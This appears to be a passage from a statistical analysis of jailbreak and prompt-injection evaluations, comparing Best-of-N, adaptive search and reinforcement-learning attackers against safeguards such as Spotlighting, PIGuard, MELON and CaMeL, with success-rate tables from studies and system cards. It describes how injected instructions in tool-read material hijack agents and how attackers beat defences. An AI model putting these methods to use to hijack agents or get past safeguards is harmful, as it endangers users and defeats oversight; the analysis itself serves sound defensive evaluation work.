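Biroli had two automated judges score the same 12 million answers from the smaller Qwen model. Granite Guardian, his main judge, flagged 4.4% of them, and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. The measured chance of a bypass per attempt therefore differed by a factor of about 15 depending on the judge.

He then labelled 500 answers by hand without seeing the judges' verdicts. An answer counted as harmful if it gave any of the requested content, even in a partial or degraded form. He left out 37 answers that he was unsure about.

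| Verdict of the judges | Share that was actually harmful |
|---|---|
| Flagged by Granite | 14% |
| Flagged by HarmBench | 79% |
| Flagged by both | 88% |
| Flagged by neither | 3% |

False alarms are especially damaging in experiments with many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless answers, a perfectly safe model has a 95% chance of at least one false bypass within 1,000 attempts, and with enough attempts every request will seem to succeed. Hughes and colleagues read the flagged answers to avoid counting false alarms. However, the program had already stopped at the false alarm, and they note that this made success on some models seem to level off too early.

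The same problem affects Biroli's evidence on the exponential turn. With Granite's labels, the turn for the smaller model came after about 100 attempts. But when he checked 97 answers that only Granite had flagged, all to the 20 hardest requests, he found that 2 were harmful. The measured chance of a bypass per attempt on those requests was therefore mostly Granite's false-alarm rate. With the stricter HarmBench classifier, the turn in his fitted model comes at about 20,000 attempts, beyond the end of the experiment.

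Judges also miss harmful answers. In the run that Biroli audited, both judges left about 3.8 million of the 4 million answers unflagged. If 3% of these were harmful, the judges together missed about 119,000 harmful answers and caught about 29,000. The 3% comes from only 3 answers out of 96, with a 95% interval of 1% to 9%, but even at 1% they would have missed about 38,000. The stricter judge's figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the true rate.

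Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found equally large differences without varying the prompt. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B in their original wording. With one answer per request, the success rate was 0% under all three of their judges. With 100 answers per request, it was 100% under a check for common refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier, and 50% under a language model with detailed scoring instructions. One of the researchers read the answers informally and put the rate at about 42%. Many of the answers that passed the refusal-phrase check were incoherent.

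In the same study, an attack that translates requests into less common languages scored 96.0% with the check for refusal phrases, the highest of the eight attacks tested, and 2.7% with the detailed instructions, the lowest. The researchers found that 31 of the 50 answers selected for one model merely translated the request back into English.

### The number and arrangement of attempts

Even with one judge, the ranking of attacks can depend on how many attempts each one gets. Feng and colleagues compared random variation with a model trained to write adversarial text, as attacks on GPT-4.1 mini. The trained model succeeded more often with one attempt per request, but random variation overtook it by the fifteenth attempt. This can happen when an attack has a small chance of succeeding on nearly every request.

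Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model, by changing both the number of attempts and their arrangement. One attack, DeepInception, uses a fixed template, and the other repeatedly rewrites the request. In the first comparison, DeepInception got one answer per request, while the rewriting attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each. In the second, DeepInception got five answers per request, and the rewriting attack ran a single search of up to five rounds.

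| Attack | First arrangement | Second arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 32% | 66% |
| Rewriting | 64% | 16% |

The rewriting attack uses feedback, since each round builds on the one before. Cutting its searches from five to one therefore removed different starting points as well as attempts, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat their runs and don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

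The DeepInception result allows a rough check on the fixed-p formula. If every request had a 32% chance per answer, at least one of five answers would succeed on 85% of requests. The observed figure was 66%, as one would expect if some requests were much harder than others. But with only 50 requests, chance could explain much of the gap.

### What has to stay the same

In these experiments, a fixed p describes a single combination of request, attack method, model, sampling setting and judge. The table shows what happened when researchers changed one of these. The figures for single requests come from Biroli's fitted averages and spreads, and the others are measured rates or counts.

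| Change | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a fairly easy request to a fairly hard one (one standard deviation either side of average) | Chance per attempt, Qwen 7B | 7% | 0.2% | Biroli |
| Adding a fixed opening text to Best-of-N | Attempts per request needed to succeed on 74% of requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 6,000 | 274 | Hughes and colleagues |
| Doubling the strength of the random variation | Median chance per attempt, Qwen 3B | 0.1% | 4.5% | Biroli |
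| From GPT-4o to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Success within 10,000 attempts | 89% | 50% | Hughes and colleagues |
| Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 | Share of answers flagged as harmful, Qwen 3B | 3.1% | 9.8% | Biroli |
| From Granite Guardian to the HarmBench classifier | Share of the same answers flagged as harmful, Qwen 3B | 4.4% | 0.3% | Biroli |

How hard a request is on one model partly predicts how hard it is on another. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took, and the correlation between rankings was 0.6 to 0.8 for most pairs of models. It was lower, 0.3 to 0.5, for a model protected by circuit breakers, a defence that acts on the model's internal workings. An evaluator can therefore guess which requests will be hardest on a new model, but must still measure how hard they are.

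The opening text is the most worrying entry for a developer. On its own it succeeded on only 6.3% of requests, but combining it with random variation cut the attempts needed by a factor of more than 20. The combined attack still did not adapt during the test, and each request presumably had a fixed p. But that p was very different from the p under plain Best-of-N, and nobody could have predicted it from the earlier results.

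For the same reason, an evaluator should be careful with requests that never produced a bypass. Of Biroli's 400 requests to the smaller Qwen model, 5 had no bypass in 10,000 attempts according to the HarmBench classifier, and 39 had none if both judges had to agree. Because the attempts were independent, the zero-failure bound applies, and the probability p that an answer to one of these requests counts as a bypass is at most about 0.03% at 95% confidence. Hughes and colleagues suggest that Best-of-N may eventually succeed on any request, which is true if p is above zero for every request. An evaluator can't tell from 10,000 attempts without a bypass whether p is zero or one in a million, and even a p of zero would apply only to attackers who used the same kind of variation.

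## Experiments with attackers that learn from failure

An attacker who varies prompts at random learns nothing from a refusal. Several groups have tested the same safeguards with both a static attack set and an adaptive attacker. The adaptive attacker usually does much better, and can get past a safeguard most of the time, even one that stopped every static attack. It is less clear how much of this advantage comes from learning rather than from making more attempts.

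Most of these experiments test prompt injection in AgentDojo, an environment where an AI agent carries out a user's requests with tools for tasks such as messaging, payments and travel. The attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a bill or a hotel review, and an attempt counts as a bypass if the agent carries out the attacker's task. AgentDojo's fixed attack texts serve as the static attack set.

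### Static and adaptive tests of the same safeguards

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published safeguards and reached success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original evaluations had mostly reported rates near zero. They tested the injection safeguards on 80 AgentDojo cases, using a search program in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the planted text after seeing the results. The program could make up to 800 attempts per case, while the static attack used a single fixed text.

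| Safeguard | Model | Static | Adaptive | Median attempts to first bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 71% | 110 |

Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text. PIGuard is a classifier trained to recognize injections, and MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it still takes the same actions. The medians cover only the cases in which the program bypassed the defense.

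The first row shows that a static rate of zero may not be evidence that a safeguard works. GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed text without any safeguard, so testing a safeguard on that model with that text would have produced a perfect result even if the safeguard did nothing.

Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model against safeguards meant to stop harmful answers, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each request. The attacker broke through circuit breakers on every HarmBench request, and through RPO, which adds protective text to the prompt, on 98% of them. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they had not merely fooled the scoring. They wanted to know whether each safeguard could be broken, and say they did not try to measure how hard that was. Their success rates are therefore a poor guide to how long a safeguard would hold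 against someone with fewer resources.

Two later studies extend the comparison. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing safeguards against five static and six adaptive attacks. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the best static attack on each safeguard succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the best adaptive attack 41.8%. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that generates a new attack for each combination of agent and safeguard, and used it to test ten safeguards and five models. All three studies included PIGuard.

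| Study | Model | Adaptive budget | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 800 attempts per case | 0% | 71% |
| Nasr and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini | 800 attempts per case | 0% | 49% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 200 attempts per case | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 200 attempts per case | 3.1% | 35.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 6 rewrites per attack goal | 0.0% | 28.0% |
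| Ma and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6 rewrites per attack goal | 0.0% | 0.8% |

The static rates all lie between 0% and 6%, while the adaptive rates run from under 1% to 71%. This spread comes partly from the models and partly from differences in what the studies count. Nasr and colleagues count a case as bypassed if any of up to 800 attempts worked, so their figure is a success rate at 800 attempts. Ma and colleagues select one final text for each attack goal and measure how often it works across different user requests, which is closer to the per-attempt rate of an attacker who has finished learning.

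### A subset chosen as vulnerable

The rise from 5.7% to 50.0% in He and colleagues' results is hard to interpret because the two rates come from different sets of cases. They measured the static rate on 420 cases. Running every adaptive attack on all of them would have cost too much, so they chose 40 for the adaptive tests, favouring those in which a fixed attack had already worked on the model without a safeguard.

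A static rate of 5.7% on 420 cases is 24 bypasses. If all 24 were among the chosen 40, the static rate on those 40 would be 60%, higher than the adaptive rate. That much overlap is unlikely, but some is expected, and the published rates don't show how much there was. With only 40 cases, an observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 66%. The direction of the result agrees with the other two studies, which used the same cases for both attacks, but the size of the gap is much less certain.

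Adaptive attacks can also fail in cases where simpler attacks succeed. On Llama 3.1 8B without any safeguard, the best of the six adaptive attacks succeeded in only 35% of the subset's 40 cases, even though the researchers had picked cases that fixed attacks could already break.

He and colleagues also trained a safeguard, RETA, which makes the agent reason about whether its next action serves the user's task. Each of the six adaptive attacks succeeded against it in at most 3 of 40 cases (7.5%). This is a good result, but it comes from the safeguard's designers, and the attacks had modest budgets. As a warning, Ma and colleagues cite a 2020 study that broke thirteen image-recognition defences that had already been through adaptive testing.

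### When the adaptive attack does worse

Ma and colleagues found several combinations in which the static attack beat the adaptive one. The table gives a selection from their 389 AgentDojo cases.

| Safeguard | Model | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.5% | 36.2% |
| ProtectAI | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| DataFilter | GPT-4o-mini | 12.6% | 33.4% |
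| DRIFT | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.4-mini | 1.8% | 1.8% |

An attacker who can learn should never do worse than one who can't, because he can always fall back on the static attack. The researchers didn't allow this fallback, because they wanted to measure what adaptation adds. Their program starts from existing attacks, including the static one, but has to return newly written text. They point out that a real attacker could use whichever attack worked better on each target. His success rate against GPT-4o-mini without a safeguard would therefore be at least 58.6%.

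Most of the reversals occur with weak safeguards. The static attack is a blunt command, which works well on an agent that follows planted commands, and a subtler text works less well on such an agent. The small differences may be due to chance. On Claude Haiku 4.5 with ProtectAI, the two rates correspond to about 11 and 5 bypasses, and Ma and colleagues ran the evaluation only once.

More information can also lower an attacker's success rate. Their program normally receives only the number of user requests each text worked on. When the researchers also gave it PIGuard's internal scores and the reason for each failure, its success rate on GPT-4o-mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. They think the program then optimized for getting past the filter and wrote texts that no longer persuaded the agent.

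### The same safeguard against different attackers

Because p depends on the attack distribution, different adaptive attackers should have different success rates against the same safeguard. He and colleagues' results show this clearly because all six attacks used the same 40 cases. On Qwen3-4B with DataSentinel, which checks incoming text with a hidden test, the success rates ranged from 7.5% to 50.0%.

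The choice of attacker can reverse which of two safeguards looks safer. A tree search, the least successful attack on DataSentinel, succeeded 7.5% of the time against it and 27.5% of the time against MELON. A genetic search succeeded 50.0% of the time against DataSentinel and 30.0% of the time against MELON. The attacks had different budgets, but each used the same settings against both safeguards, so the budgets alone can't explain the reversal.

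The attacker's knowledge of the safeguard also matters. Nasr and colleagues' search program reached a 76% success rate against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B without a description of how MELON works, and 95% with a full one. Ma and colleagues found a much smaller effect from changing the language model that writes the attacks, with success rates between 24.9% and 28.0% for three models. The attack method mattered more than the model in their comparison, as the best of four earlier methods reached 18.1% against the same safeguard and agent with an equal budget.

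People can still do better than such programs. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and compared the results with their search program on 29 combinations of task, model and safeguard. The program succeeded on 69% of them. Of the three participants who tried all 29, one reached 75% and the other two did worse than the program. Together, the participants broke all 29, partly because up to several hundred people attacked each combination while the program had a single run. In other cases automation does better. The UK government's AI Security Institute has built an automated attack that beat classifiers which had withstood long human testing.

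The competition also gives a per-attempt rate, the share of submissions that worked, but this rate is hard to interpret. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 43.7% succeeded with it, which probably doesn't mean that Spotlighting helps attackers. Participants differed in skill, some may have sent the same text many times, and a prize for the shortest working text encouraged them to keep submitting after their first success. The rate therefore combines beginners' first attempts with refinements of texts that already worked.

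### What a plateau means

Success curves for adaptive attackers tend to rise quickly and then level off. Nasr and colleagues report that their search usually plateaus after 100 to 200 of the 800 attempts allowed.

The figures for PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro allow a rough estimate of the hazard, the chance that an attempt breaks a case that has survived so far. The search broke 71% of the cases within 800 attempts, half of them within the first 46. About 35.5% of all cases therefore broke in the first 46 attempts, an average hazard of about 0.95% per attempt. Over the remaining 754 attempts, the average hazard was about 0.11%, roughly a ninth as high. If it had stayed at 0.95%, the search would have broken over 99.9% of the cases within 800 attempts.

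Such a drop has two possible explanations. The remaining cases may be harder because the easy requests drop out first, as they do with random variation. Or the search may be stuck on an unpromising line of attack. These explanations lead to very different forecasts. If 29% of the cases are immune to this kind of attack, a fresh search won't break them. If instead each run has a 29% chance of getting stuck, whatever the case, three independent runs would leave only about 2% of cases unbroken.

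Nasr and colleagues favour the second explanation, at least in part. They saw large differences between runs and expect several parallel searches to do better than one long one. The competition supports them, because participants broke all nine combinations on which the search had failed. The plateau in those cases was therefore a limit of the search program rather than of the safeguards.

A plateau can also be temporary. Ma and colleagues gave their program two, six and twelve rewrites against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, and its overall success rate rose only from 26.0% to 28.0% and then 30.8%. The rate on the banking and messaging tasks had levelled off by the sixth rewrite. But on the travel tasks, most of the increase came after the sixth, when an evaluator watching the overall rate might already have stopped testing.

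By the sum rule, if a success curve levels off permanently below 100%, the hazards for the remaining cases add up to a finite total. A flat stretch in a finite test shows only that the hazard has become small for one attacker using one method. It can't establish that the total is finite, and the next attacker may start with a different method.

### Zero leaks in 15,000 attacks

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) reports much longer campaigns against a chatbot that held three secrets in its instructions. The attacker, also a language model, made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds and built on the most successful ones. It made more than 20,000 attempts across the study. Each reply received a severity score, and the researchers counted a safeguard as broken at 0.9, the score for a reply containing all three secrets.

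They tested nine configurations, including a chatbot without any safeguard, which gave up everything within ten rounds. The table shows the other eight.

| Safeguard | Attempts before it broke |
|---|---|
| Screening of incoming prompts | about 390 |
| Security rules in the instructions | about 490 |
| Markers around the user's text | about 840 |
| Ranking of instructions by priority | about 2,470 |
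| Security rules repeated at both ends | about 2,770 |
| All safeguards except the output check | did not break in 5,000 |
| Output check alone | no leaks |
| All safeguards together | no leaks |

Deep and colleagues conclude that every safeguard relying on the model to protect itself eventually broke. By their own threshold, each such safeguard broke on its own, but the combination without the output check did not. That combination leaked only fragments, in 23 of 5,000 attempts, with a severity of at most 0.10. Most of the authors work for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing, and the paper recommends such testing. This doesn't invalidate the measurements, but it is a reason to judge the conclusion separately from them.

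The output check is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the secret instructions. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks. It also describes six runs of 5,000, or 30,000 in total, so 15,000 may be the count for each of the two configurations with the check. Even with the lower figure, the zero-failure bound on the average chance of a leak per attempt would be 0.02%.

That bound is of little use here, because the output check and the scoring program both look for exact strings from the instructions. If the check covers every string that the scoring program counts, and the code works, a reply that would count as a leak can't reach the attacker. The failure rate f(x) is then zero for every input x, and an attacker gains nothing by changing his attack distribution. The researchers could have predicted zero leaks without running the experiment, and 15,000 more attempts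 would only have checked further for programming errors.

This impossibility applies only to the kind of leak they tested. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss a secret that comes out in altered form, such as reworded text. Such leaks may have occurred without anyone noticing, and the attacker was not rewarded for finding them because they would have scored zero. The researchers suggest adding a program that judges meaning to catch altered leaks, but concede that such detection can't be fully deterministic. With that kind of check, the chance of a bypass would again have to be measured.

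Other safeguards make certain attacks impossible by limiting what the agent can do. Nasr and colleagues left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted material, because an injection in that material is guaranteed to fail in most of their scenarios. Ma and colleagues tested one such system, CaMeL, and neither attack succeeded more than 1.8% of the time on any model. With GPT-5.4-mini, both attacks succeeded in about seven cases, all travel tasks, so rewriting the text apparently did not help the attacker.

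With no attack present, CaMeL also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the GPT-4o-mini agent completed from 66.7% to 26.3%. An agent that does very little is hard to misuse, and Ma and colleagues cite an evaluation on another benchmark in which CaMeL completed no user tasks and no attacks succeeded.

### Learning or persistence

In every safeguard that broke, Deep and colleagues saw a long stretch of scores near zero followed by a sudden jump. An attacker who learned how to beat the safeguard could produce this pattern, but so could one with a fixed chance of success per attempt. If that chance is 1 in 2,770, the attacker has a 49% chance of failing 2,000 times in a row, and the first success will look just as sudden.

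Comparing early attempts with late ones gives better evidence of learning. With security rules at both ends of the instructions, 0.4% of attempts leaked something in a campaign of 25 rounds, compared with 3.8% over 277 rounds. If every attempt had an independent 3.8% chance, the probability of seeing at most one leak in the first 250 attempts would be less than 0.1%. The true probability is higher because the attempts were not independent: each round built on the last. Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with a constant rate. Most of the leaks were minor, though, and a rising rate of minor leaks doesn't prove that the chance of a full break also rose.

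Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker improved during training. Against DataSentinel, the attacker's score stayed low until it found a few partly successful texts, then jumped. Against other safeguards, the score rose smoothly. This is direct evidence that attackers learn, but the score includes partial progress, so it can't be converted into a per-attempt bypass probability.

It is harder to say how much of the gap between static and adaptive rates is due to learning. In Nasr and colleagues' comparison, the static attacker has one text and the adaptive one has up to 800 attempts. A program that made 800 random variations without learning would also have beaten the single text, perhaps by a wide margin, as the Best-of-N experiments suggest. Ma and colleagues come closer to separating the two effects by comparing one fixed text with one final adaptive text. But their attack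 program chose that final text from several candidates, and an attacker who wrote the same number of candidates without learning and kept the best would have gained something too.

The results are also rarely detailed enough to reconstruct the hazard. Ma and colleagues give rates at three budgets for one safeguard, He and colleagues give only final success rates, and Nasr and colleagues give medians and one curve. Deep and colleagues follow whole campaigns but report only one break for each safeguard. If the chance were fixed at 1 in 2,770, a tenth of campaigns would succeed within about 290 attempts and another tenth would need more than 6,300. If the attacker had to learn for 2,000 attempts first, hardly any campaigns would succeed early. Twenty campaigns against one safeguard, each from a fresh start, would probably be enough to distinguish these cases. Another twenty without feedback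 to the attacker would show how much the learning helped.

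## Success rates by number of attempts in developers' reports

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it issues with new models, give the success rate of prompt injections after one attempt and after 10, 15, 100 or 200. These figures allow a direct but rough test of whether the per-attempt probability is fixed. If every attempt had the same chance p of success against every target, the success rate after k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. Most of the reported rates are lower than this formula predicts from the one-attempt rate, sometimes by a wide margin. We would expect this if some targets are harder than others, but we can't tell from it whether attackers learn.

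### Predictions from the one-attempt rate

The figures come from four sources. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for Opus 4.5 on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat gives results for Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface, without added safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) use a newer Gray Swan benchmark, which also covers other developers' models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

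Because of rounding, each prediction is a range. A published rate of 0.2%, for example, could stand for anything between 0.15% and 0.25%.

| Model | Rate at 1 attempt | Attempts | Fixed rate predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 37.9–38.5% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.1–99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 (July) | 0.5% | 15 | 6.5–7.9% | 5.5% |
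| Opus 5 (July) | 0.2% | 15 | 2.2–3.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 3.1% | 15 | 37.2–38.1% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5 (September) | 0.4% | 10 | 3.4–4.4% | 3.6% |
| Opus 5 (September) | 0.4% | 15 | 5.1–6.5% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 (September) | 0.6% | 10 | 5.4–6.3% | 4.9% |
| Fable 5 (September) | 0.6% | 15 | 7.9–9.3% | 6.5% |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | 0.1% | 10 | 0.5–1.5% | 0.7% |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | 0.1% | 15 | 0.7–2.2% | 1.0% |

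Nine of the twelve reported rates fall below the predicted range, and none lies above it. The three that fit are weak evidence for a fixed rate. Two of them are for Fable 5.1, and only 5 of its 7,124 runs on the benchmark ended in a successful attack, which is too few to test any formula. Success against it also clearly varied by scenario. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time in graphical computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. With rates this low, such differences can't pull the total far below the prediction in only 15 attempts.

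The Opus 4.5 figures show the decline best because they give rates at three widely spaced numbers of attempts. The hazard is 4.7% on the first attempt, then averages about 3.9% over attempts 2 to 10 and about 0.65% over attempts 11 to 100. Someone who measured only ten attempts might have considered a fixed rate a tolerable approximation.

### Unequal scenarios

The average hazard can fall without any single target becoming harder, as in the experiments with random variation. Suppose 58% of the scenarios have a fixed 8% chance of a bypass per attempt and the other 42% have a fixed 0.1% chance. The success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts are then 4.7%, 33.2% and 62.0%, very close to the reported figures for Opus 4.5. Many other mixtures would fit about as well, so the example shows only that two fixed rates are enough to produce figures like these.

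Opus 5's computer-use results from July show that success rates can differ widely between scenarios. Gray Swan's attack program made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All 15 successes came from the same scenario. The success rate was therefore 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the 0.54% average does not match the rate in any of them.

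For tests of this kind, the cards give two figures, the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios broken at least once. These allow a second check on the formula. If p is the same everywhere, applying the formula to the share of successful attempts should give the number of broken scenarios.

| Model and test | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken, predicted | Scenarios broken, reported |
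|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 40 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Mythos 5, coding | 0.45% | 24 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8, browser use | 31.5% | 126 of 129 | 81 of 129 |
| Opus 5, browser use | 3.70% | 41 of 129 | 11 of 129 |
| Fable 5.1, computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

All rows are for models that reason before answering ("extended thinking") and have no added safeguards. The last row comes from the September card and the others from July. Only Fable 5.1 matches the prediction, and it had two successful attempts, which happened to fall in different scenarios.

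The Opus 4.6 figures are probably also based on counts of scenarios. The 78.6% rate matches 11 out of 14, and the 57.1% that VentureBeat gives for the same test with safeguards matches 8 out of 14. If so, all 200 attempts failed in three of the 14 scenarios without safeguards, even though the average attempt succeeded more than one time in six.

### What an attempt is, and whether the attacker can learn

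The tests in the two cards differ in what they count and in how the attacker gets his attacks.

| Test | One attempt | Where the attacks come from | What the rate measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | One attack from the set | A fixed set from public competitions (July: 1,130 attacks, 28 scenarios; September: 1,804 attacks, 37 scenarios) | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts |
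| Coding | One of 200 tries at a scenario | Shade, an attack program trained on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models | Share of all attempts, and of scenarios broken at least once |
| Computer use | One of 200 tries at a scenario | Shade, optimized on the same 14 scenarios | Same as for coding |
| Browser use | One of 10 tries at a scenario | Professional testers; in the September version, attacks developed against Opus 4.7 | Same as for coding |

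Neither card gives the formula for the benchmark's rates, but they seem unlikely to be plain averages over runs. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card states that attacks on Fable 5 succeeded in 1.13% of the runs that a substitute model answered and in 1.43% of the runs that Fable 5 answered itself. An average over all runs would fall between these two figures, but the published one-attempt rate is 0.6%. The rate could be lower because every scenario has equal weight, however many runs it had.

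An attacker who draws from a fixed set can't learn during the test, so the shortfall on the newer benchmark is not evidence for or against learning. Shade, the attacker in the coding test, does learn, but mostly beforehand. Gray Swan trains it against earlier Claude models and then, according to the Fable 5.1 card, runs it unchanged against the latest ones. If Shade does improve between its first and two hundredth attempts, the published rate wouldn't show it, because that rate pools all 200.

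An attacker who learns can also produce a shortfall. Suppose half the scenarios are impossible to break. In each of the others, the attacker has a 2% chance per attempt for the first ten attempts, then learns enough to raise it to 4%. His average success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts are 1%, 9.1% and 49%, whereas a fixed rate of 1% per attempt predicts 9.6% at 10 attempts and 63% at 100. An evaluator who saw only these averages might conclude that further attempts were becoming less effective, although the attacker's chance per attempt had doubled in every breakable scenario. To detect the improvement, she would need the order of successes within each scenario, which the cards' summary rates don't include.

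### The same model in different settings

The per-attempt success rate can vary more between settings for one model than between models in one setting. VentureBeat reports that the attack that succeeded against Opus 4.6 on 17.8% of attempts in computer use never succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even with 200 attempts. The next table gives the rates from Anthropic's Opus 5 card for four models with extended thinking, without and then with added safeguards.

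| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% → 2.09% | 7.14% → 5.11% | 31.5% → 0.08% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% → 0.18% | 0.54% → 0.25% | 3.70% → 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% → 0.09% | 2.25% → 1.46% | 0.93% → 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% → 0.41% | 0.82% → 0.46% | 29.7% → 0% |

For coding and computer use, the added safeguard is a set of probes that check incoming material for planted instructions before the model acts on it. For browser use, the safeguard is "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

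Mythos 5 was about as hard to attack as Opus 5 in coding, but its attack success rate in browser use was 66 times its rate in coding. Sonnet 5 did worst in computer use. The models' coding results would not have predicted their ranking in browser use. The comparison is limited because the browser test differs in both its attacks and its setting, and the cards don't separate the two effects.

The safeguards also moved the browser from Opus 4.8's most vulnerable setting to its least vulnerable. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 with auto mode in 1,290 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.23% per attempt. But they come from 129 scenarios with ten attempts each, and the earlier tables show that successes cluster strongly by scenario. Counting scenarios instead gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of scenarios that an attacker of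 this kind could break within ten attempts. Neither bound covers an attacker who has practised against auto mode itself.

Extended thinking has no consistent effect either. On Opus 4.8, the success rate in coding was 7.03% with thinking and 17.44% without it, but in browser use it was 31.5% with thinking and 17.8% without it.

Evaluators can also get the setting wrong. Gray Swan found that its runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had allowed thinking because a default had changed. The July card gives Opus 5 a computer-use rate of 0.39% under that label, and the September card, with the error fixed, gives 3.57%. The September tests differed in one other way, so the error may not account for the whole increase.

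### When another model answers

The other difference is that the September tests were the first to include answers from substitute models. Anthropic runs classifiers for a different danger, misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When one of them blocks a request, an earlier model may answer instead, usually Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity. Opus 5's rate in the coding test rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, with 27 scenarios broken instead of 13. Opus 4.8 had answered 57% of the requests.

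The effect was larger for Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded on 9.26% of its coding attempts, but Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. A classifier that makes the system safer against hackers can therefore also make it easier to hijack, because it sends requests to a weaker model.

The classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 received, and it presumably diverted the ones that looked most like cyberattacks. The remaining 369 may have been easier to resist, so the zero-failure bound calculated from them, 0.8%, may be too low for Fable 5.1 on the full set of requests. The 9.26% is accurate for the product a user gets, which combines two models and a rule for switching between them.

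This effect is smaller on the newer benchmark, where Fable 5.1's success rate was about the same whichever model answered. Opus 5's rate at 15 attempts still rose from 2.0% in July to 4.8% in September, but the more likely cause is the nine scenarios and 670 attacks that Gray Swan added in between.

### A stronger attacker on the same scenarios

For the September card, Gray Swan also trained a stronger version of Shade, for longer and on more varied attacks, and ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios with the same 200 attempts each. This comes close to changing only the attack distribution. The table gives the share of successful attempts for models with extended thinking.

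| Model | Earlier attacker | Earlier attacker, with probes | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Against the stronger attacker, the success rate rose 34-fold for Opus 5 and about 65-fold for Sonnet 5. The earlier attacker hijacked Opus 5 less often than Fable 5.1, but the stronger one hijacked it more often, with or without probes. This is the clearest evidence in the cards that the per-attempt bypass probability p depends on both the attacker and the safeguard.

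Anthropic says the stronger attacker has unrealistic advantages, because it trains on the scenarios it will face and gets many attempts at each. It notes that real attackers usually don't know the target system and risk detection with each new attempt. This is a fair reason not to read 90.93% as a forecast, but it doesn't make the lower figures better forecasts, because the earlier attacker had the same advantages and differed only in its training.

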